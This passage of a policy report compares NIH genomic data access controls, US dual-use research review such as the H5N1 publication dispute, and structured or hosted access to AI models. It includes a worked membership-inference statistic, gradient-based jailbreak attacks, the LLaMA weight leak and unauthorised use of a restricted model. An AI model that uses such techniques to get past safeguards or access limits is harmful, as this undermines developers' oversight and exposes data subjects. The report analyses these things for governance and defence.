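NIH has since tightened its security rules and its limits on who may apply. Since 25 January 2025, researchers requesting data have had to attest that their institution meets the federal security standard NIST SP 800-171, or an international equivalent if they work outside the United States, but an attestation is only a promise. Falvella (2026), NIH's chief information officer, writes in *Strengthening Trust and Leadership* that most research institutions had not previously needed to follow specific security standards, which made them easier targets than hospitals or government agencies.

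In September 2025, NIH (2025) issued common standards for repositories. Repositories must now use NIH committees for every review, follow a standard procedure, include the same minimum terms in their agreements, verify users' identities and keep logs. A repository that can't comply has to stop giving access, move its data to one that can, or ask NIH to remove the restrictions on particular datasets. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires a named senior official to sign a statement that the repository has met the standards and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

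The original notice set 25 February 2026 as the final deadline. Jacobs's slides from April 2026 give later dates of 1 April for the security standards and autumn for the transparency rules. GAO has closed its recommendation on monitoring researchers, judging it implemented because NIH now has an audit trail and a procedure for identifying suspicious users. These measures should make it harder to apply under a false identity. But once a researcher has downloaded a file, the repository's logs can't record what happens to it on a university's computers. NIH's All of Us programme avoids this problem by making researchers work inside a secure research environment.

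The larger change was a ban based on location. In April 2024, NIH told its committees to reject new requests from people and institutions in six "countries of concern". A year later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) prohibited all access by institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

These countries had accounted for about 7% of requests in fiscal 2023, almost all of them from China. Committees had approved their requests at about the same rate as others, and none of the 40 violations between 2018 and 2024 involved these countries. NIH officials told GAO that a small number of requests had raised doubts about the applicants' identities or motives, and that reviewing more than 2,500 requests a year from these countries was too much work. US intelligence agencies had also warned that foreign governments could use Americans' genetic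 data for surveillance or coercion. The violation count depends on people reporting themselves and would probably not reveal spying, so the lack of violations is weak evidence against the ban. The ban is still a blunt measure, because it excludes cancer researchers along with intelligence officers.

The ban clearly departs from NIH's practice of judging requests by their purpose. The same rule would have odd effects on interpretability tools. For example, Alibaba's researchers could not request an unfiltered SAE of their own Qwen models from an American developer.

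### How group averages exposed individuals

Access committees control the original data, but scientists also publish statistics they calculate from it. These statistics are the closest equivalent in genomics to an interpretability artefact, and NIH has changed its policy on them.

People carry two copies of most of their DNA, and at many positions a copy can have one of two variants, called alleles. An allele's frequency is the share of a group's copies that have that allele. Before 2008, NIH openly published these frequencies for whole studies, because an average over hundreds or thousands of people seemed to reveal nothing about any one of them.

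*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures Using High-Density SNP Genotyping Microarrays* (Homer et al., 2008) showed that a study's allele frequencies can reveal whether someone took part in it. The paper presented a forensic test for whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample that contains DNA from many people. The same test can be applied to a study's allele frequencies because they resemble such a mixture.

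The test needs the person's own genetic data, the published frequencies from the study, and frequencies from a reference group with similar ancestry. For each variant j, it computes

D_j = |Y_j − P_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

where Y_j is the share of the person's two copies that have the variant (0, 0.5 or 1), P_j is the frequency in the reference group and M_j is the frequency in the study. D_j is positive when the person is closer to the study than to the reference group. A single variant shows almost nothing, so the test combines all s of them:

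T = mean(D) / (sd(D) / √s)

Here sd(D) is the standard deviation of the D values, which measures how much they vary. If the person wasn't in the study and the reference group is a good match, T should be close to zero. A value above 2 would then occur by chance only about one time in 40.

For a small example, take a study of ten people and look at four variants.

| Variant | Person (Y) | Reference (P) | Study (M) | D |
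|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 |
| B | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 |
| D | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05 |

The person is closer to the study on three of the four variants. The D values have a mean of 0.0375 and a standard deviation of about 0.063, so T = 0.0375 / (0.063 / 2), or about 1.2, which could easily occur by chance. With 400 independent variants and the same mean and standard deviation, the denominator would be ten times smaller and T would be about 12, which chance could not plausibly explain.

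Participants are harder to detect in a larger study, but size does not protect them enough. In a study of N people, each participant moves the average by 1/N of the difference between their own value and the average of everyone else's. The random variation in the average shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. T therefore grows roughly with √(s/N), so exposing a participant in a study ten times as large takes ten times as many variants. In 2008, a commercial chip could already measure about half a million variants, and Homer and colleagues could detect a person who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

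The test could also reveal information about a person's health. If the frequencies came from the patients in a schizophrenia study, for example, a match would suggest that the person had schizophrenia. But the attacker needed to have the person's genetic data already, and a poorly matched reference group could produce a high T for someone who was never in the study. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun et al., 2009) found that false positives were considerably more common in practice than the original work had suggested.

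NIH responded quickly in 2008 by taking the frequencies off its public pages and requiring researchers to apply for them, as they did for individual data. In November 2018 it made the summary results of most studies public again because it had concluded that the benefits to research outweighed a small risk to privacy. Doctors who find an unusual variant in a patient, for instance, can use the frequencies to see how common it is in healthy people. Institutions could still ask NIH to restrict results from sensitive studies, such as those on stigmatised conditions or small, identifiable communities.

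NIH's first decision, to close the data, was reasonable, since nobody yet knew how practical the attack was. The long delay was harder to justify after later work had shown the attack's limitations. NIH had no fixed date for reconsidering, and an AI developer who withholds features because of a suspected risk could easily make the same mistake.

But the parallel is limited because an open-weight model's weights are already public. Anyone can use them to train another SAE, so withholding a feature can only make something harder to find. Published allele frequencies gave outsiders information they could not get elsewhere, because the individual data stayed closed, so withholding the frequencies could keep that information secret.

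### AI models and other derived data

A generative model trained on genetic data may memorise some of it and later reproduce it in response to a user's prompt. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) therefore classifies such models, including their parameters, as derived data. Approved researchers may train these models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who also have approval, and must delete them when the project closes. NIH called this an interim position, and in May 2025 it asked for advice on how to prevent leaks while still encouraging people to develop and use such tools.

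The same issue would arise if Goodfire gave a researcher its removed features. The researcher might extract one steering vector and publish it in an appendix, or release a classifier built from several of the features. An access agreement that covered only the original file would regulate neither. NIH's approach would be to restrict both along with the source, but restricting everything a researcher produces would keep useful safety work from the people who need it. NIH itself strongly encourages researchers to publish their findings, and its 2018 decision treats most summary results as safe to release.

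NIH also allows hosted access to a tool made from restricted data. Geneticists often measure only some of a person's variants and estimate the rest by comparison with a large reference panel, a method called imputation. With one NIH-backed server, they can upload their own data and receive encrypted results without seeing the panel. The server deletes the data after seven days. NIH doesn't let approved researchers set up servers like this. In December 2025 it asked whether to allow this, provided that the researchers guard against attacks that could expose the panel and that a federal agency funds or operates the server.

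That question was part of a broader proposal by NIH (2025) that would require its researchers to protect several kinds of human data, including genomic data, precise locations, personal health data and images of the face or head. Researchers could share these openly only if either participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk to be very low, or a federal law or international agreement allowed it. NIH also suggested saying in its guidance that access to summary results typically should not be controlled.

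The draft also defines controlled access, which would require a repository to review each request in advance, verify the applicant's identity, restrict sharing with the countries of concern and meet a recognised security standard. NIH said that a repository doesn't qualify if it only registers its users or gives them non-binding guidance. Neuronpedia's login would not count as control by this definition. Goodfire's email procedure includes advance review, but the company has not described any identity checks or security requirements for applicants.

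Comments on the proposal closed on 18 March 2026. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, asked NIH to clarify what institutions would have to do (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy and Genomic Data Sharing*). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, still described the proposal as under consideration in November 2026.

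## How does dual-use research review decide what may be published?

A data access committee controls who may use data that scientists have already collected. Reviewers of dual-use research of concern (DURC) act earlier and judge the research itself. They ask whether a life-science project could readily help someone cause serious harm and, if so, whether the scientists should change it, keep part of it private or abandon it. In the United States, these reviews mainly decide what the government will fund, and officials have little power over what journals print. When officials asked two journals to withhold details of bird flu research in December 2011, the plan failed in just over three months.

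### What reviewers examine

Much of biology could help someone do harm, so dual-use research of concern (DURC) is meant to be a narrow category. The 2014 US policy, quoted in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024), defines it as research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield something others could directly misapply, creating a significant threat with broad consequences for health, farming, the environment or national security.

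Reviewers working under that policy checked whether the research involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and whether the experiment was one of seven kinds, such as those that make an agent more harmful, help it spread or make it resistant to treatment. They then judged whether someone could foreseeably misuse the results directly. Judging misuse is much harder than checking an agent against a list, because it depends on who might want the results, what else they would need and how well health services could respond.

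Under official guidance, reviewers consider what type of misuse is possible, how easy it would be, how bad the consequences could be and what benefits the project offers. They then choose from measures such as extra training, closer monitoring, tighter security, a different experimental design and a plan for communicating the results. They can also recommend stopping the project.

### From a list of pathogens to a test of consequences

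The US government has rewritten its rules several times, and the 2026 version replaced all the earlier ones.

| Policy | What it covers | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Funded research with listed agents and seven kinds of experiment | Funding agencies |
| 2014 | The same kind of research, with duties for universities and other institutions | Institutional committees, with funding agencies |
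| 2017 | Work that enhances pathogens able to cause a pandemic | A federal panel, before funding |
| 2024 | Both DURC and enhanced pandemic pathogens, with a broader definition | Institutional committees and federal agencies |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, if the work could have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | Researchers, institutional committees and one independent federal body |

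*Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for Congress, describes the powers that agencies gained in 2012. An agency that found dual-use research of concern among its projects had to work out a plan with the researcher or institution to reduce the risks, and could write that plan into the grant. If the plan wasn't enough, the agency could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researcher to voluntarily leave details out of a paper. To compel secrecy, an agency had to classify the research, because a 1985 presidential directive keeps basic research open unless the government classifies it.

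The 2024 policy combined the separate rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) and pandemic pathogens. It also broadened the definition of DURC to include research that someone could misuse "with no, or only minor, modification", and it no longer required the possible consequences to be "broad". In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement policy and directing agencies to suspend funded research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" work, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new and more dangerous properties.

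The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this research by seven outcomes much like those in the older DURC policies, but applies them to any biological agent. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences.

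Under the new rules, a virologist who wants a federal grant must first decide whether her project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could become it, and confirm her answer in writing. If it could, she and a committee at her university analyse the risks and benefits before she applies. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. If an agency then wants to fund the project, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

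That material goes to a single federal review body, whose members include specialists in medicine, biosecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practical, and the agency then decides. If the agency funds the project, the university committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the work unexpectedly becomes the banned kind, she must stop and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

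The policy covers publication in much less detail. A risk plan can require the virologist to warn a journal before she submits a paper. Editors "could consider" giving such papers a stricter review than usual, but they don't have to.

Much of this system was unfinished in late 2026. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the federal body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and it gave universities until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. Projects suspended under the 2025 order remain suspended until the guidance and the review process are in place.

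### The H5N1 papers

The 2012 policy came out during a dispute over two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. H5N1 rarely passes between people, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections. Two NIH-funded teams had separately made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread in humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his team's paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*. According to Gottron and Shea, NIH did not know that the results could be misused until the teams submitted the papers.

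In autumn 2011, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel, to review both manuscripts. The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. It had never recommended this before. In 2005, it had supported open publication of research on the reconstructed 1918 pandemic flu virus.

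The Department of Health and Human Services passed the request on in December but had no authority to enforce it. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that the editors agreed to consider leaving out details only if the government found a way to share the full results with the flu researchers and public health workers who needed them. Officials began looking for one. In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they later extended.

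The World Health Organization held its own meeting in February, where experts recommended publishing the papers in full. They also saw a problem with sharing the details selectively, because countries that supply flu virus samples expect, under an international agreement, to share in the benefits of research on them. If the United States restricted the results, some countries might stop sending samples.

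NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. The members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. The US government accepted this advice on 20 April, as The Scientist reported in *Publish H5N1 papers, says US govt*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Dutch export rules delayed Fouchier's paper, which *Science* published on 22 June.

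### Why the board changed its mind

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the official reasons for the reversal. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and that the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that withholding the results would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse and that its benefits would take longer to arrive.

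Those reasons don't include the lack of a way to share the details selectively, but the board knew about it. Its later draft report says that members asked about progress at the March meeting and learned that the government was still looking for a secure method. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, remembered a firmer answer. He said in GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that officials had told the board that "various legal and security impediments" made selective sharing impossible. CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) adds that Imperiale called this a major factor in the reversal, because it left the board with an all-or-nothing choice.

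The board's own documents therefore show that it voted without a sharing system available, while the claim that this changed the result rests mainly on Imperiale's account. That account is believable because the editors had made a sharing system their condition for leaving anything out. But the lack of a system can't fully explain the vote, since six members faced the same choice and still voted against publishing Fouchier's results. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that NIH had planned a biased agenda for the meeting. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes the agency's detailed denial.

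Export-control laws, which restrict sending weapons-related technology and information abroad, made selective sharing harder than few people had expected. Basic research is normally exempt, but only if scientists share it freely. When the two teams agreed to withhold details, they lost the exemption, and both US and Dutch controls took effect. Officials had to obtain special export licences before foreign experts could read the revised papers at the March meeting, and the experts had to return their paper copies afterwards.

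In the United States, the restrictions could apply within a single laboratory. The law treats sharing controlled information with a foreign citizen as an export, even if both people are in the country, so a professor might have needed a licence to discuss unpublished details with a foreign student. A violation could lead to a fine or prison.

Fouchier was still subject to Dutch law after the American decision to publish. In April he said that he had not yet sent his revised paper to *Science* because of the export rules. Once he submitted it, the journal would have a constitutional right to publish it in the United States, and the Dutch government wanted to prevent that. This account of how export law interfered comes from press interviews with the people involved. In its documents, NSABB says only that sharing sensitive results raises complex legal questions.

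The board still wanted a sharing system. When it recommended publication, it also told the government that scientists would soon produce results too dangerous to publish widely but too useful to keep from everyone. In November 2012 its draft report left the design of such a system to later discussions. *Nature*'s editors had said they would not consider removing key details from the journal's future papers or limiting access to selected readers. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for readers with a need to know.

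### How consistently institutions judge risk

Committees at different universities might each review projects well and still make different decisions. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) tested how much individual reviewers disagree. The researchers asked 18 people with experience of reviewing dual-use research of concern and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. None of the projects involved a listed agent, so the policy did not require a formal review.

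For two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five possible levels, and the students' ratings were no more scattered than the experts'. On average, any two experts agreed on whether to endorse only 60% of the eight possible safety measures, which is hardly better than chance. The experts endorsed an average of 2.4 measures per project, and two people picking measures at random at that rate would agree about 58% of the time.

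The official questions didn't seem to change the students' minds either. They rated each project after reading about it and again after working through questions adapted from the government's guidance, and their average ratings were nearly the same.

A small committee can also miss a serious objection by chance. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on spreading protective viruses to crops through insects wanted to stop it. If a share p of all experts would stop a project, the chance that five randomly chosen experts include none of them is

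(1 − p)⁵

If a quarter of experts want to stop a project, a randomly chosen five-member committee has a 24% chance of including none of them. One in eight experts wanted to stop a project on making the drug psilocybin in bacteria, so about 51% of such committees would include nobody who wanted to stop it.

Real committees probably disagree less than this, because Greene and colleagues asked people to work alone, without being able to question the researchers, and deliberately chose borderline projects. But borderline projects most need review, and the 2026 policy will send more of them to committees because it no longer limits review to listed agents.

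Institutions' resources for review also vary. In spring 2024, Gillum and colleagues surveyed 520 people in the United States, mostly biosafety and biosecurity staff. Only 20% of respondents from one-person teams said their institution reviewed experiments that the policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) didn't cover, compared with 56% of those from teams of five or more. University staff rated their funding for DURC oversight at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for a legally required programme for dangerous pathogens. Respondents overall gave the DURC policy an average of 2.8 out of 5 for its effectiveness at reducing risk. Many skipped questions, and the ratings are opinions, so they are only a rough guide to how well the system works.

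There is little evidence about what reviews cost. *Institutional Cost of Compliance* (2023), by COGR, an association of research universities, includes one university's figures for fiscal year 2018. There, 0.3 of a full-time post covered dual-use research of concern (DURC) and several other duties, including the rules on cannabis research. That is cheap, but it suggests that nobody there had much time for difficult cases. The figure leaves out the hours that researchers and committee members spend on reviews and any delay to the research.

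### Objections to the system

Scientists have complained about vague rules for years. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a response to proposals NSABB made before the 2024 policy, warns that extending review to all pathogens under an ambiguous definition would slow most American microbiology and drive young scientists away. The 2026 policy did extend review to all pathogens. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the reaction, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, says the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, and that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease.

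The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025, about half of which study tuberculosis, will stay suspended. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

Lists are clear, but they can miss unexpected dangers. In 2001, researchers working on mousepox accidentally found a way to make vaccination fail in mice. Mousepox is harmless to people, but smallpox is a close relative. Gottron and Shea doubted that the 2012 policy would have caught the experiment, since its list covered only certain agents. A broad definition would catch more of these surprises but leave other researchers unsure whether it applied to their work. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* proposes a compromise, with standard screening questions for every project, a quick review for those that seem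 low-risk and a national panel for difficult cases. This would probably help, but the screening questions would need testing, because the official ones did little to help Greene's students.

Critics also complain that researchers and their employers review their own work, although both want the grant. NIH's first count in 2012 gives some reason for concern. The agency found 785 projects that used listed agents and labelled ten of them dual-use research of concern. All ten were among the 381 projects at outside institutions; the other 404 were in NIH's own laboratories. At the same rate, NIH would have labelled about eleven of its own projects this way. Those projects may have been safer, but NIH was also reviewing its own work.

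Independent review doesn't guarantee stricter decisions. Reason (2025), a magazine that favours limited government, reports that critics complained the federal panel set up in 2017 reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. A high approval rate could mean that the panel was lenient, or that researchers had dropped their riskiest ideas before applying. To catch under-reporting, the 2026 policy lets the new federal body audit up to 25% of the projects that researchers declare free of concern each year, but it sets no minimum.

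Review came too late in the H5N1 case. By the time NSABB saw the papers, the experiments were over and the journals had the manuscripts. Scientists also discuss unpublished work at seminars and conferences, so some of the information may already have spread. NSABB argued for finding problems early in a project, and later policies moved much of the review to the funding stage. But early review can't catch results that researchers don't expect, as in the mousepox case. For these, the 2026 policy relies on scientists to stop and report themselves, much as NIH relies on data users to report their own violations.

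### Reviewing an interpretability tool before release

Neither a paper nor an SAE can be taken back once it is published, so a review is more useful before release than after it. The developer is also in a stronger position than NIH was in 2011, because it both makes the file and decides whether to publish it, without needing to persuade an editor. But nobody outside the company has to agree that the decision was sensible.

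US dual-use policy wouldn't supply that outside check because it covers only the life sciences. Even there, it doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

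A developer copying the DURC process would struggle to write an equivalent list. Biologists could name 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment because they already knew a good deal about which diseases kill people and how they spread. Interpretability researchers have no agreed list of dangerous features. Even if they had one, it would be hard to apply because features can be mislabeled or have both good and bad uses. A reviewer would therefore learn more by asking what someone could do with the whole file.

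NSABB's draft report is a better starting point. It lists four signs that flu research may need restricted publication: the results could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are weak, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. A study doesn't have to show all four, and one very serious risk can outweigh the rest.

An SAE of an open-weight model easily satisfies the last three. A user with modest skills could start steering the model on the day of release, and the developer could not interfere with a copy on someone else's computer. The decision therefore depends mostly on how much harm the features could do. Goodfire was mostly worried about graphic descriptions of crimes, which are far from the kind of harm NSABB had in mind, so under this test it could probably have published the features it removed. An SAE that helped people get weapons instructions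 out of a much more capable model would need a stricter review, which would also have to consider what those people could do with the weights alone.

The reviewers would still disagree, so the procedure matters. Greene and colleagues recommend that committee members form a view in private and share it before any discussion, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't sway the rest. They also want reviewers to describe the specific harm they fear and how it would come about. A developer could adopt both practices with almost no effort or expense, and could use several outside reviewers to reduce the chance of missing a serious objection.

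The H5N1 case suggests having a system for sharing restricted results ready before a review decides to withhold anything. Gottron and Shea list what the government would have had to settle: who would store the restricted results, who would judge requests, how to penalise people who passed the information on, and how to share it across borders. Goodfire has settled who stores the features and judges requests, but its public documents don't cover penalties or researchers who want to publish what they learn from the removed features.

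The developer should also check export law before sharing anything selectively. If export rules cover the technology, features given only to approved researchers may not qualify for the exemption for openly published research. Fouchier's experience shows how awkward it is to discover this problem after agreeing to withhold something.

Withholding can be temporary. NSABB counted delay as a form of restricted communication, and suggested that scientists might hold back a flu result until countermeasures were widely available. A developer could similarly keep an unfiltered SAE private until it had tested whether the features make a model more dangerous, and set a date for the decision in advance. If the tests found little risk, it could then publish the file. If it tested only after publishing, it would learn of any danger too late to withhold the file.

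## How do AI developers give different users different levels of access?

AI developers can offer hosted access, which lets people use a model without getting a copy of it. By contrast, NIH lets approved researchers download genetic data, and in the H5N1 case officials looked for a way to send the full papers to selected readers.

### Access without a copy

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach and set out the theory behind it. Because users have to log in, the provider can log and limit their requests and block those who break the rules. It can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

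Shevlane distinguishes two types of control. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what purpose. They include software, such as a filter on the model's answers, and procedures, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or building their own version. Use controls depend on this second type, because anyone who can modify or rebuild the system can omit the use controls.

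OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of tiered access. The company allowed some uses (such as extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (such as spam), and judged the rest case by case. It could enforce these rules because every request passed through its servers.

Developers can instead publish some parts of a system and withhold others. Shevlane argues that this works for facts, such as medical records, but badly for tools, because a user either knows too little to use the tool or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, while the rest could get no text from it. Goodfire's filtered SAEs have a similar problem, since anyone who can supply the missing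 features has the whole tool.

### From text to weights

Hosted access ranges from black-box access, where an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers, to white-box access, which gives full access to the model's internals, including its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) both list the levels in between.

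| Access | What the user receives | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers to chosen prompts | Find failures by trial and error |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model was to choose each possible next token | Search for harmful prompts more efficiently; measure how well the model predicts text |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on chosen examples | Test whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back |
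| Gradients | How a small change in each number would change the output | Build stronger attacks automatically |
| Activations | The model's internal numbers, to read or to change | Look for concepts with an SAE; steer the model |
| Weights | A complete copy | All of the above, with no limits or logs |

These levels aren't strictly ordered. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without giving them its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the provider's computers but can't copy the weights. Separately, a developer can share background information such as training data, code and the results of its own tests, which helps auditors trace a fault to its cause.

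### Why auditors want more than text

Text-only audits can reveal failures, but their main weakness is that they can't rule them out. There are far too many possible prompts to try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test questions can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit conservatives and liberals. An auditor with access only to the model's text can do no more than collect answers and look for a slant. Access to activations, the numbers the model computes internally, also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do it, the model probably doesn't represent the user's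 politics, which is much stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than a set of answers with no visible slant.

Deeper access also makes attacks more effective. An attacker with access to gradients can use a program to calculate which changes to a prompt will bring a model closer to a forbidden answer, while an attacker with only text access has to rely on trial and error. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open-weight models, then tried them on the closed ones.

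Casper and colleagues base their case on other people's research and have no trial comparing matched teams of auditors with different levels of access. Three of the paper's contributors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and would benefit from deeper access. Anthropic's later auditing test partly supports their case. NLAs helped, but SAEs, which also need activations, did not reliably help, so deeper access lets auditors use better tools but doesn't guarantee that the tools work.

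*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that text-only audits test how the system will actually behave, work on any type of model and carry less risk than audits with deeper access. On this view, text access is the minimum for a useful audit, but when an auditor needs more is still an open question. The two papers are compatible because the access an auditor needs depends on what they want to learn. They can start checking whether a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions by asking it for some, but they have to examine the model's internals to learn why it refuses.

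Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what kinds of model access safety researchers use. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on a programming interface alone, while five of the 15 papers on evaluating models did. In 14 of the interpretability papers, the researchers studied models they or their employer had built. Nine used open models, and two combined several kinds of access. One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything".

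The sample leans towards industry because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and then added work that cited them. The interviews are also dated. Researchers said then that interpretability methods were too immature for the largest models, but Anthropic has since used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6. People who study a model's internals still need to read and alter its activations, though, and outside the large companies they do this mainly on open-weight models.

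Bucknall and Trager recommend research interfaces that give trusted researchers deeper access, with a board independent of the company's own research reviewing each project. They also want old versions to stay available so that others can repeat the work. Goodfire's closure of its hosted service shows that such access can end. However, trusted researchers who receive confidential details may be unable to publish results that depend on them.

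Several methods can protect the weights during a deep audit. Auditors can work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, or sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. They can also write their tests on a mock version of the model and send the code to the company to run on the real one. Still, Casper and colleagues expect developers to restrict access unless the law requires them to grant it.

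### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Anyone could read the paper, but people needed Meta's approval to download the weights. Meta considered applications case by case from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research.

The scheme kept the weights restricted for about a week. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta kept the application process open. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the process, but maintained that the release struck the right balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also sent copyright notices to have some online copies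 and download tools removed, but this couldn't remove the copies on people's own computers.

On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses, and stopped reviewing applicants' research. The leak may have influenced that decision, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want developers to build on its models.

NIH could recall data because it knew who had downloaded it. Meta had a list of approved users too, but it was of little use once copies had spread to people who weren't on it. One dishonest or careless recipient is enough to cause this. If each of n recipients has an independent chance p of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is

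1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a file, the chance of a leak is 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Approved downloads therefore suit files that few people want. The modest download figures for Goodfire's public SAEs suggest that few people would want the features it removed, so approved downloads could suit those features if the company keeps the list of recipients short.

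### Anthropic's tiers for security work

Since then, the most elaborate access schemes have been for models that are good at hacking. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. Finding such flaws can help an attacker break into a system or help its owner repair it. Anthropic therefore offered the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

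By June the partners had reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model without authorization since the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group used this person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was located online. The group reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI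 model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. But the damage was easier to contain than in Meta's case. The group used Mythos Preview, but there is no sign that it obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. Anthropic had to notice the group first, though, and the group had used the model for about two weeks before the story broke.

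In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a broader scheme with published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each of which relaxes the filters that normally block risky security requests.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals, including independent researchers | Organisations whose teams test security by attacking systems | Organisations with authority to test critical systems such as power grids |
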